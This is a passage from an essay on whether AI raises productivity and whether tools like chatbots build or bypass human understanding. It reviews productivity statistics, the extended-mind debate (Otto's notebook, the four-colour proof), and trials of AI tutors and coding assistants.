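American productivity growth has recovered since the 2010s. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the bureau's preliminary estimate that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent from July to September. Quarterly rates vary widely, and the rise over the whole year was 2.1 per cent. Growth has averaged 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, which is well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but only equals the average since 1947. The bureau's average for the current cycle was already 2.2 per cent in March 2026, so it did not rise during a year in which AI improved very quickly.

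Estimates of productivity growth also depend on the starting date. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares growth of about 1.3 per cent a year from 2013 to 2019 with 2.4 per cent since 2022. But output per hour fell by 1.5 per cent in 2022, and some of the growth since then made up for that loss.

Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) describes a $400 bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon on productivity growth this decade. Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than 1.8 per cent a year through 2029. He is ahead, and Gordon now needs growth to average less than about 1 per cent a year for the rest of the decade. But Brynjolfsson could win even if gains don't compound, because 1.8 per cent is below the long-term average.

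It is also unclear how much of the recovery comes from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on aggregate productivity was still small. They thought that the recent pickup mostly reflected causes that predate generative AI, but that AI would probably have large and lasting effects.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve study, sorts industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in highly exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly consistent over time. If AI were already making a large difference, productivity growth in the highly exposed industries should have begun to speed up relative to the others.

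Surveys of company executives help to show why the effect is small:

| | American survey | Four-country survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 734 financial executives | Nearly 6,000 executives |
| Date | Late 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Gain so far | About 0.6% in 2025 | None at nearly 90% of firms over three years |
| Expected gain | About 1.8% in 2026 | 1.4% over three years |

The American figures come from *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which calculated the gains from the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI. In the other survey, which covered the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69 per cent of firms used AI, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. *Thousands of CEOs admit AI had no impact on employment or productivity*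 (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the executives themselves used it for only about 1.5 hours a week. The two results can be reconciled, because if one firm in ten gained 6 per cent and the others gained nothing, the average would be 0.6 per cent.

Most firms were also spending little on AI. In the American survey, the median large company expected to spend $258 per employee on it in 2026, and the median smaller one $357, mainly on subscriptions, services and training. In the 1990s, much of the productivity gain came from giving each worker more equipment, but in a later summary, Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15 per cent of the near-term AI gains to additional capital.

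Executives thought AI had raised productivity by more than their own revenue and employment figures implied. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue lags behind productivity gains and doesn't reflect improvements in quality. The executives may also have been too optimistic, as were the programmers in METR's first trial, who believed AI had helped them when it had slowed them down.

A large gain on one task can also produce a much smaller gain for the whole company. Soto and colleagues note that making programmers 10 per cent faster at writing code need not make their firm 10 per cent more productive if the bottleneck is elsewhere. Frey expects checking to be the bottleneck. If an AI system drafts a contract in a minute, a lawyer still has to verify it, which takes time and the expertise that the system was meant to replace. Frey accepts that this matters less where mistakes have minor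 consequences and results are easy to test. Checking is a reason for slower gains at present, but the burden could shrink as AI becomes more reliable.

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Baslandze and colleagues cite one by Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise multifactor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel based their forecast on earlier technological revolutions and expected an extra 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Even at the top of their range, productivity would be only about 14 per cent higher after a decade, close to the gain from the computer boom. Both forecasts predate the most capable AI systems, and the surveys predate most of 2026, so none of them is a good guide to what AI could do now.

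Whether the gains fade this time may depend on what kind of invention AI is. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues observe that some innovations, such as the light bulb, speed up growth only until everyone has adopted them. They contrast these with general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and lead to further inventions, and with inventions such as the microscope, which improve the process of inventing. This last kind is close to Engelbart's C activity. Baily and colleagues think generative AI has the characteristics of both a general-purpose technology and an invention that improves inventing, though they expect it to take time to spread. A few years of faster growth could not confirm that view of AI, because a one-time gain would look the same.

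### What output per hour leaves out

A compounding loop could exist without appearing in these statistics, especially in science. The bureau's main measure covers only about 76 per cent of the economy, leaving out governments and non-profit institutions, which do a lot of basic research. National accounts also value much research by its cost, so a discovery that takes half the effort may count as half the output. Carollo and colleagues mention the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. This major mathematical result will hardly affect output per hour unless someone uses it to make something people buy.

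Productivity statistics also omit the benefits of free goods. A person who uses Wikipedia instead of buying an encyclopedia may be better informed, but the encyclopedia sale disappears from the statistics. Time saved at home is missing too. Rogelberg describes a study of the browsing records of 200,000 American households, which found that generative AI made online chores such as planning a trip between 76 and 176 per cent more efficient. People spent the saved time with friends or watching television. This was probably good for them, but it didn't add to measured output, and watching television is unlikely to lead to better tools.

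Output per hour does not measure comprehension. In the invented pump-repair company, the fault-finding program would raise measured productivity even though the technicians could explain fewer faults. If a technician learned why a pump kept failing but repaired no more pumps, measured productivity would not rise.

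## Does a person understand what only their tools hold?

In the invented pump company, the technicians who used the fault-finding program could explain fewer faults than before. A defender of the program might answer that the knowledge is in the program, which is part of the H-LAM/T system Engelbart wanted to improve. Engelbart attributed amplified intelligence to that whole system. If a person and a program can be intelligent together, perhaps they can also understand together, in which case the technicians have lost nothing.

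Engelbart didn't claim that people understand whatever their tools hold. In his example, an augmented architect gives a colleague the record of the reasoning behind a building, which Engelbart called its "thought structure". The colleague's machine then holds the reason for every wall, though the colleague hasn't read any of those reasons yet. Engelbart expected the colleague to search the record for insights, so he probably thought that understanding came from the searching.

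### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) made the best-known argument for the bolder view. They argued that a person's mind can include things outside the body, though they indicated in a footnote that Clark believed this more strongly than Chalmers did.

Clark and Chalmers took their first example of thinking from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps and can turn a shape either mentally or by pressing a button. Turning it 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds mentally and about 300 with the button, including the time to choose the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit. If a player had a brain implant that turned shapes as fast as the button does, most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers saw no good reason to treat the button differently,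 since the only obvious difference is that it is outside the skull, and whether that matters is the point in dispute.

The philosopher Brie Gertler gives the example of a calculator that someone keeps clipped to them at all times. She finds the second part of the argument, which concerns beliefs, more contentious. In that part, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. The argument then has four steps:

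1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her.
2. Information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding action, wherever it happens to be.
3. The address in the notebook plays that role for Otto.
4. Otto therefore believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and part of his belief was outside his body.

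Clark and Chalmers set out four conditions that make Otto's case convincing. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, whereas a tourist who consults a guidebook only once would not meet this condition. He can get at the information easily. He automatically trusts what he finds. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook. They were unsure whether this last condition was necessary.

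One objection is that Otto could lose his notebook. Clark and Chalmers replied that sleep and drink interrupt Inga's memory too, and that the information only has to be generally there when needed. In 1998 they reasonably expected the internet to fail several of the conditions for most people, but a smartphone now meets the first two for many owners.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which Clark and Chalmers partly defended as a proposal about how people ought to use the word "belief". They argued that their usage gives simpler explanations of what Otto does, and it does help predict where he will walk. Someone interested in other things, such as how memories fade or change one another, has less reason to adopt it.

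### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about Clark's view, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy, is to assume that anything closely connected to a thinker is part of the thinking. A nerve releases chemicals that make a muscle contract, for example, but the release is not part of the contraction.

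They think the nature of a process decides whether it is cognitive. They propose that real cognition involves "nonderived content", which is meaning that does not depend on anyone's agreement. The ink marks in Otto's notebook refer to a street only because English speakers share certain conventions, whereas nobody had to agree on what a pattern in Inga's brain would mean. They add that brains and tools process information by different principles, but admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

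Some of their evidence for that difference is out of date. They pointed out that brains can handle language and recognise faces in varied conditions, while phones, cameras and personal computers could not. Ordinary phones now do both. Brains and phones may still work on different principles, but the argument can no longer rest on what the devices cannot do.

Clark (2006) replied to the pencil joke that a pencil can be part of a system that thinks, even if the pencil itself doesn't think. A single brain cell doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, but nobody concludes that brain cells play no part in arithmetic. Clark also pointed out that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles, whose meaning in set theory is conventional, so some genuine thinking seems to use conventional meaning. Adams and Aizawa answered that the convention explains how someone came to have such an image, but that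 what gives the image its meaning inside the head is a separate matter.

Other philosophers side with Clark on the fallacy. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the extended mind against the charge. Zed Adams (not the Fred Adams who wrote about the pencil) and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also deny that the main argument commits it, but they add the demanding condition that thinking spreads across a person and a tool only if the system as a whole takes responsibility for what its symbols mean.

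The charge seems fair against anyone who argues only from the close connection between a person and a tool. It is weaker against Clark and Chalmers, who argued from the role the notebook plays. But even if they are completely right, their example shows only that a notebook can hold Otto's belief about an address, not that it can hold understanding.

### Storing an explanation

Suppose Otto's notebook also contains the entry "The footbridge closes in high winds because gusts make the deck twist." He can look this up and repeat it to a visitor. The visitor asks whether the bridge would close in heavy rain, or whether a stiffer deck would let it stay open. The entry doesn't answer either question, so Otto has to work out the answers.

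The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills makes this kind of ability central to understanding. On her account, someone who understands why something is so can, at least to some extent:

- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in their own words;
- infer the conclusion from the reasons, and find the reasons when given the conclusion;
- do the same when the case is similar but not identical.

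Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, has a related standard for theories. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists when they can see roughly what it implies without an exact calculation.

Paulina Sliwa argues that understanding why something happened is simply knowing why it happened, which people can learn from a reliable informant. If she is right, Otto's entry may give him some understanding of the footbridge. The disagreement over whether understanding requires more than knowledge matters less in practice than it first appears. Even on Sliwa's account, a person who can also reason about rain and stiffer decks knows more about why the bridge closes, so Otto's one sentence gives him little understanding on either view.

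### A calculator, a team and a proof

A calculator gives 1,786 for 38 × 47. Someone who understands multiplication can tell that an answer of 17,860 must be wrong, because 40 × 50 is only 2,000, and that changing 38 to 39 adds another 47. Someone who knows only which keys to press can't work out either of these things. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish enhancing a person from giving them a useful tool, and describe the usual view that a calculator relieves its user of mathematical reasoning without improving their ability.

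A supporter of the extended mind could object that the key-presser handles the altered case by typing 39 × 47 and reading off 1,833. Hills's account of the abilities leaves open whether the person must have them without the calculator. But the key-presser and calculator together still couldn't explain why the answer rose by 47. The calculator doesn't produce explanations, so counting it as part of the user's mind would add speed and accuracy but not the ability to explain the answer.

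Teams are harder to judge, because someone on the team does have the explanation that the others lack. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team had arrived at its result. He concluded that either people can know something without having the evidence for it, or the knowledge belongs to the group. Clark and Chalmers allowed that one person's beliefs might be partly in another's head, given enough trust, reliance and ready access. They suggested that a favourite waiter might store a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* separates this idea from distributed cognition, which studies how people and their equipment share work and does not credit the result to any individual.

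Suppose somebody asks the physicists what would have happened if their detector had been warmer. An engineer can estimate how its signals would have drifted, and an analyst can use that estimate to work out the effect on the result. The team can explain its work and deal with a new case, so it passes Hills's tests. But it passes only while its members can talk to one another, and the team's understanding doesn't give any individual author an understanding of the whole experiment.

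The four-colour theorem is the opposite case, because everyone can know it is true without anyone having a satisfying reason why. Under the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved it in 1976 by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that this smallest map must contain at least one. A computer then took more than a thousand hours to check that any map containing one of these arrangements can be shrunk to a smaller map, and that if four colours are enough for the smaller map, they are also enough for the original. It follows that the smallest map needing five colours can't exist.

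The American philosopher Thomas Tymoczko (1979) argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Until then, a mathematician could read a proof through and check every step. Nobody could do that with this one, so people accepted the theorem partly on evidence that the computer was reliable, much as physicists accept a measurement. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius called Simon so completely that "Simon says" becomes an acceptable step in their proofs. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although there is better evidence for trusting computers.

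Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. People also make mistakes when they survey. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found a significant error, which Appel and Haken were able to correct, in the part of their argument done by hand. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof-checking program to verify the whole theorem, including the calculations. That removed almost all reasonable doubt, but left people no better able to explain why four colours are enough.

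The weaker theorem that six colours are enough for any flat map has a short proof. Every such map has a country with at most five neighbours. If we remove that country, colour the rest, and put it back, its neighbours use at most five of the six colours, so one is free. Anyone who follows this understands why six colours are enough. They can also adapt the proof to a map drawn on a doughnut, where some country always has at most six neighbours, so seven colours are enough. In Appel and Haken's proof for four colours, a reader can understand the strategy but has to take the long list of cases on trust.

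Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a particular time if the person doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether to accept the result. It is essentially opaque if a being of that kind could never know them all. A patient mathematician could follow any one of Appel and Haken's cases, but couldn't realistically work through all of them by hand. Counting the computer as part of the mathematician's mind doesn't help much, because the computer checked the cases without producing a short reason that anyone could use elsewhere. The same question now arises about long computer-checked proofs that AI systems have written.

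### Mistaking access for understanding

People may not notice when their tools hold an explanation that they lack. In 2015 the psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments on this. In the basic design, one group searched the internet for answers to questions such as how a zip works, while the other considered the same questions without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things, such as how tornadoes form, without outside help. The people who had searched rated themselves higher.

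The difference remained when the comparison group read the same text the searchers had found, and when the search engine returned nothing useful. In one experiment, people chose the brain scan they thought would match their own brain while they answered such questions, and searchers chose scans showing more activity.

High ratings alone don't prove that anyone was wrong, since the searchers could have been more accurate than the others. A study by Adrian Ward, described by the British Psychological Society, checked people's predictions against a test. People who had answered questions with Google's help predicted that they would do better on a second test without it, but they did no better than people who had not used Google.

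Later work has generally found the same inflation. In four experiments reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023), people who searched for explanations were more confident than people who only read them. The reason is less clear. Flanagin and Lew (2023) found qualified support for the idea that people take the ease of getting information as a sign of their own ability. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a Duke University dissertation with nine experiments, concludes that the effect depends on which cues are available during the search. So the internet need not always make people overconfident, and designers might be able to reduce the problem.

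People also make this mistake without a computer. *Too humble for words* reviews evidence that people think they can explain a natural phenomenon better when they hear that experts understand it. Asking people to explain how something works is a good remedy, because they usually discover gaps in their understanding. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining one thing can also expose the illusion of understanding an unrelated one.

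Someone who accepts the extended mind thesis could say that the searchers were right to count the internet as part of themselves. Their answers would still be wrong, because they were asked what they could explain without it. Ward's participants also planned around knowledge they didn't have. If the pump company's technicians make the same mistake, they will feel that they understand pumps and see no need to study them.

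### Generative AI as part of the mind

A notebook only returns what Otto wrote in it, but a chatbot can explain, draw inferences and handle altered cases, which are the abilities on Hills's list. In 2025 Clark applied the extended-mind argument to generative AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argued that AI systems can in principle become part of a person's cognitive system, and that users therefore need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that ensure the outside help improves their thinking instead of degrading it. *Doom Researching* contrasts a researcher who keeps the judgement and uses AI only to convert a unit with one who hands the judgement over by using AI to decide which questions matter and what to conclude.

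This advice is hard to reconcile with the original conditions, because Otto trusts his notebook automatically, while a careful user checks what a chatbot produces. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes automatic endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI fail, and concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". It instead uses José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders" for tools that add to a person's abilities without requiring such trust. These extenders can still weaken those abilities, create dependence or manipulate the user.

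"Consulted, not extended" is a little too strict, because people also question their own memories when something seems odd. A user could trust a chatbot on familiar matters and check its surprising answers. But Clark and Chalmers's third condition still conflicts with comprehension, which includes the ability to spot errors, because it requires people to give up most of the checking. A chatbot's new answers also fail the fourth condition, because the user has never considered them before.

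*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) applies distributed cognition to delusions that people develop with a chatbot. If a trusted tool can be part of someone's thinking, it can also be part of their mistakes. In *The Extracted Mind*, Loock proposes that advanced tools may take a skill out of the person instead of extending it. A philosophy lecturer describes a similar worry in *The AI extended student mind*. First-year students had called ChatGPT a useful extension of their minds, but the lecturer thought it often removed the struggle that makes education worthwhile. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) suggest the category of "midtended" cognition for work that falls between what a person intends and what an outside process contributes.

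Clark has also applied the idea to chatbots. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, built Digital Andy, a chatbot that looks up passages from 58 of Clark's publications before it answers. They asked whether this outside store made Digital Andy an extended system, in the way Otto's notebook makes him one. They decided that it didn't, so even Clark, the idea's leading advocate, evidently doesn't think easy access to a library is enough.

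The classification also has practical consequences. Clark and Chalmers noted that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) makes this argument about companies that restrict a chatbot users rely on for reasoning, and holds that they owe those users a justification even if the chatbot only supports thinking from outside.

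Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot why mould keeps growing in one corner of the bedroom. It answers that damp air condenses there because the outside wall is cold. The tenant always has the chatbot to hand and accepts the answer. The main views would then treat the tenant as follows:

| View | When the tenant understands the mould |
|---|---|
| Extended mind, for beliefs only | The saved answer may count as the tenant's belief, but this doesn't settle whether the tenant understands it |
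| Extended mind, with Hills's abilities | When the tenant and the chatbot together can explain the mould and answer new questions about it |
| Mind inside the head, with Hills's abilities | When the tenant can work out, without the chatbot, that warming the wall or drying the air would help |
| Adams and Maher's condition, applied to understanding | When the tenant and the chatbot together answer for the explanation, and correct it if the real cause is a leaking pipe |

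On the second view, a software update could deepen the tenant's understanding while the tenant slept. This is a strange result, though the view would suit a tenant who only wants to get rid of the mould. Engelbart wanted his architect to know why the building had its shape, which is closer to the third view. The third view also has a practical advantage, because a researcher can test for that kind of understanding by switching the chatbot off.

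## Do language-model tools build understanding or bypass it?

In several trials, researchers have had people use a chatbot and then work without it. These people sometimes did worse than those who never had the chatbot, and sometimes better. The result seems to depend largely on which part of the work the tool took over. A tool builds understanding if it helps the user do the step they would learn from, such as finding the method for a maths problem, but bypasses understanding if it does that step for them.

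### Pupils and programmers with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, one group used GPT Base, a plain chat interface to OpenAI's GPT-4. A second used GPT Tutor, a version of the same model that, according to Knowledge at Wharton, drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only ordinary resources such as the textbook. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

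GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent compared with the textbook group, but its users scored 17 per cent lower in the exam. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127 per cent, and its users did about as well in the exam as the textbook group. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but despite their higher practice scores, GPT Tutor's users learned only roughly as much as they would have without it.

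Most GPT Base users asked for the answer, and the answers it gave were right only 51 per cent of the time, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. GPT Tutor probably made fewer mistakes because of the teachers' input, so some of its advantage may have come from accuracy rather than the hints.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect in adults who already knew how to program. They gave 52 developers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before, and half had an assistant running GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

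The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. (Anthropic gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent, a gap of 17 points.) The gap was widest on debugging questions. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to recognise them. The AI group was not significantly faster, taking about 23 minutes against 25.

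Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
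| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, and took less than three minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But the groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked how the library worked may have been more curious programmers to begin with. The conditions also favoured delegation, since Shen and Tamkin paid a flat $150 and told everyone to finish as fast as they could.

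### Essays and office work

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), a study from MIT, attracted far more publicity. In it, 54 people wrote short essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while headsets recorded their brains' electrical activity. Activity in different brain regions was least closely linked in the ChatGPT group. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

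Critics objected to the small sample and to the analysis of the brain recordings, which involves so many comparisons that some will look significant by chance. The suggestion of a lasting "cognitive debt" depends heavily on a fourth session, in which only 18 people swapped conditions, nine in each direction. Weaker links between brain regions may also mean only that people were doing less work, as one would expect with a writing aid. The quotation result is easier to interpret. It suggests that people remember little of a text they didn't compose, but it doesn't show that they have become worse at writing.

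For office work, the main evidence is a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025), who collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Both findings are correlations between self-reports. METR's first trial showed that programmers can be wrong about whether AI saved them time, so the workers' reports of how hard they thought may also be unreliable. Easy tasks could also produce the same pattern, because people trust AI with them and see little to think about.

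### Tutors in classrooms

The 2026 trials of AI tutors were much larger. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a report by Google and Fab AI, describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons. The feature ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro at first and 3.0 Pro for the last part. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic and wrote starter questions, students worked in pairs with Gemini, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

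Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside organisation wrote the tests. Students already good at maths gained most. The trial estimates that a student who started one standard deviation below average would gain about 0.06 standard deviations, while one who started the same distance above would gain about 0.45.

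In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Struggling students in some year groups practised on Khan Academy, a free learning website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches without giving answers. Their maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what Oreopoulos and Low would expect from Khan Academy without the tutor.

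The likely reason is that the students hardly used Khanmigo. Almost all of them tried it at least once, but the median student wrote to it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way". At about $15 per student a year, the program is still cheap for what it achieves.

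The best evidence that AI can improve unaided performance comes from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. The trial covered 7,200 students, mostly in applied science, statistics and business subjects. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, which were randomly assigned to get them immediately or a term later. Many instructors built coaches that ask questions or tutors for exam practice, and some had students interview simulated clients. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations when analyzed by student and 0.26 when analyzed by class. Both intervals are wide, and the lower one starts at 0.02.

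The trial was too small to show which designs worked. It also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the effort that went into it, because an instructor who spends weeks working out where students get stuck may teach better with or without a chatbot. A trial that FutureEd describes also suggests that teachers' effort matters. When schoolteachers got an AI assistant for their own work, their students felt less motivated, and the students of weaker teachers scored lower in final exams. The lead researcher suspected that the teachers were delegating the work to the assistant.

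Li and colleagues found gains, but other major studies, including the Turkish trial, found losses. They attribute the difference to instructors designing tools for their own classes, whereas other researchers gave everyone the same tool. This explanation is plausible, but they couldn't test it because no class in their trial used a centrally designed tool. In Sierra Leone, a standard tool raised scores when teachers planned the lessons around it.

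### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that learning takes effort, and the tools differ in how much of that effort they leave to the learner. In Sierra Leone, Gemini asked a guiding question in 76 per cent of its messages and gave a direct solution in only 2 per cent. GPT Base gave most of its users direct solutions instead of guiding questions.

But complete solutions can teach people too. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people working on maths problems. Those who got worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for those who got no help. A worked solution is useful to someone who studies it, especially after getting stuck, because they know which step they were missing, while someone who copies it before trying the problem doesn't know where they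 would have got stuck.

This makes the timing of help important. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 British pupils on a maths website that opened a tutoring chat only after a wrong answer had revealed a misconception. Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages and a human tutor checked them. Pupils who had this help solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, against 60.7 per cent for those with a human tutor alone. Both groups got help only after an attempt, so the trial didn't test timing, though its result is consistent with the idea that help works best at that point. Kosmyna's fourth session did vary the order of assisted and unassisted work, but with far too few people to show which order is better.

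The choice of test matters at least as much. If Bastani and colleagues had stopped after the practice sessions, GPT Base would have looked like a success. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI. Programmers who learn with AI can produce work there that is no better than that of programmers who let AI do their practice for them. Yao argues that supervised, AI-free contests help distinguish the two groups, though the evidence is observational.

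Results also depend on what the comparison group gets, as they did with Logo. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with both human tutors and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. An AI tutor can therefore look less impressive when compared with a good tutor than with no tutor. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, particularly in rural areas, so students there may have had more room to improve.

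Newer models have replaced every model named in these trials, and this affects some findings more than others. A current model would rarely get a school maths problem wrong, so students who copied its answers would no longer learn mistakes half the time. But copying correct answers would give them no more practice than copying wrong ones. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pooled earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between users of ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Both models are now old, so this is weak evidence about today's models. Shen and Tamkin expect programmers to learn less with AI agents than with a chatbot, because an agent's user doesn't even have to work out what to ask.

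### Designing for understanding

Giving hints instead of answers has the strongest evidence, since it prevented the loss in the Turkish trial. But this can be hard to enforce. One instructor in Li and colleagues' trial rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, but it kept giving details away. A student who can't get an answer from one chatbot can open another. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Withholding answers can also discourage weaker learners, and in Tennessee most students with a hint-giving tutor ignored it.

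In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) left the answers available but gave people a reason not to ask for them. They had 704 British adults practise fractions and then take a test without AI. Most practised with an assistant, running the open model GPT-OSS-120B, that offered guidance first and a full answer only on request. Some users got feedback after each problem on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points if they asked for more help.

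| Group | Problems on which users asked for the full answer | Correct during practice | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Across the groups, feedback raised test scores from about 60 per cent to about 65, the same level as people who practised alone. The points made no detectable difference. Maier and colleagues note that students with unrestricted AI in the Turkish trial had not noticed that they were learning less, and feedback of this kind could correct that mistake. It briefly interrupts the user after every problem. Paid volunteers put up with that, but someone with a deadline might turn the feedback off.

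Another approach is to have people reason before the AI recommends anything. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) describe an experiment in which people chose investment funds for an imaginary client. One tool, RecommendAI, proposed funds immediately. The other, ExtendAI, first asked users to write down their own plan and reasons, then added comments on what they had overlooked. ExtendAI's users ended up with slightly better diversified portfolios and made fewer trades. However, writing out a plan takes effort, and some people valued RecommendAI's fresh ideas. Preferences were evenly split between the two tools.

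The extra support doesn't have to take more time. Zhang and Reicherts also worked with airline pilots on deciding where to land when they can't reach their destination. A table that tracked nearby airports and highlighted possible problems led to less blind reliance than a direct recommendation, and decisions took about as long. Pilots decided faster only when they had both the table and a recommendation, probably because by then they knew enough to check the recommendation quickly. These experiments measured decisions made with the tool, so they don't show whether anyone decided better afterwards without it.

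A tool can also prompt people to reconsider a draft. If a manager drafts a memo in favour of moving the office, it might ask which costs would change the conclusion. Zhang and Reicherts report that a chatbot's questions led experienced investors to consider points they had neglected, though the questions were fixed and sometimes irrelevant. A language model could fit its questions to the draft. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe several such prototypes, including a deliberately ignorant "co-learner" and an assistant with separate modes for giving answers and asking questions. They also note that people at work usually want to finish, so a tool that slows them down has to show why the delay is worthwhile.

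Interactive representations are the closest of these designs to what Engelbart had in mind for his architect. The tenant with mould in the bedroom could raise the wall's temperature with a slider on a diagram and watch the condensation disappear. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe prototypes that turn speech into text or text into pictures, and others that let people mix rough sketches with working code. The evidence for these designs is the thinnest, mostly prototypes and arguments. Eight classes in Li and colleagues' trial used interactive simulations, but nobody can tell how much the simulations added. Interactive representations may also reduce understanding, because writing a request forces people to work out what they want, and dragging something across a screen may not.

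### One question, two tools

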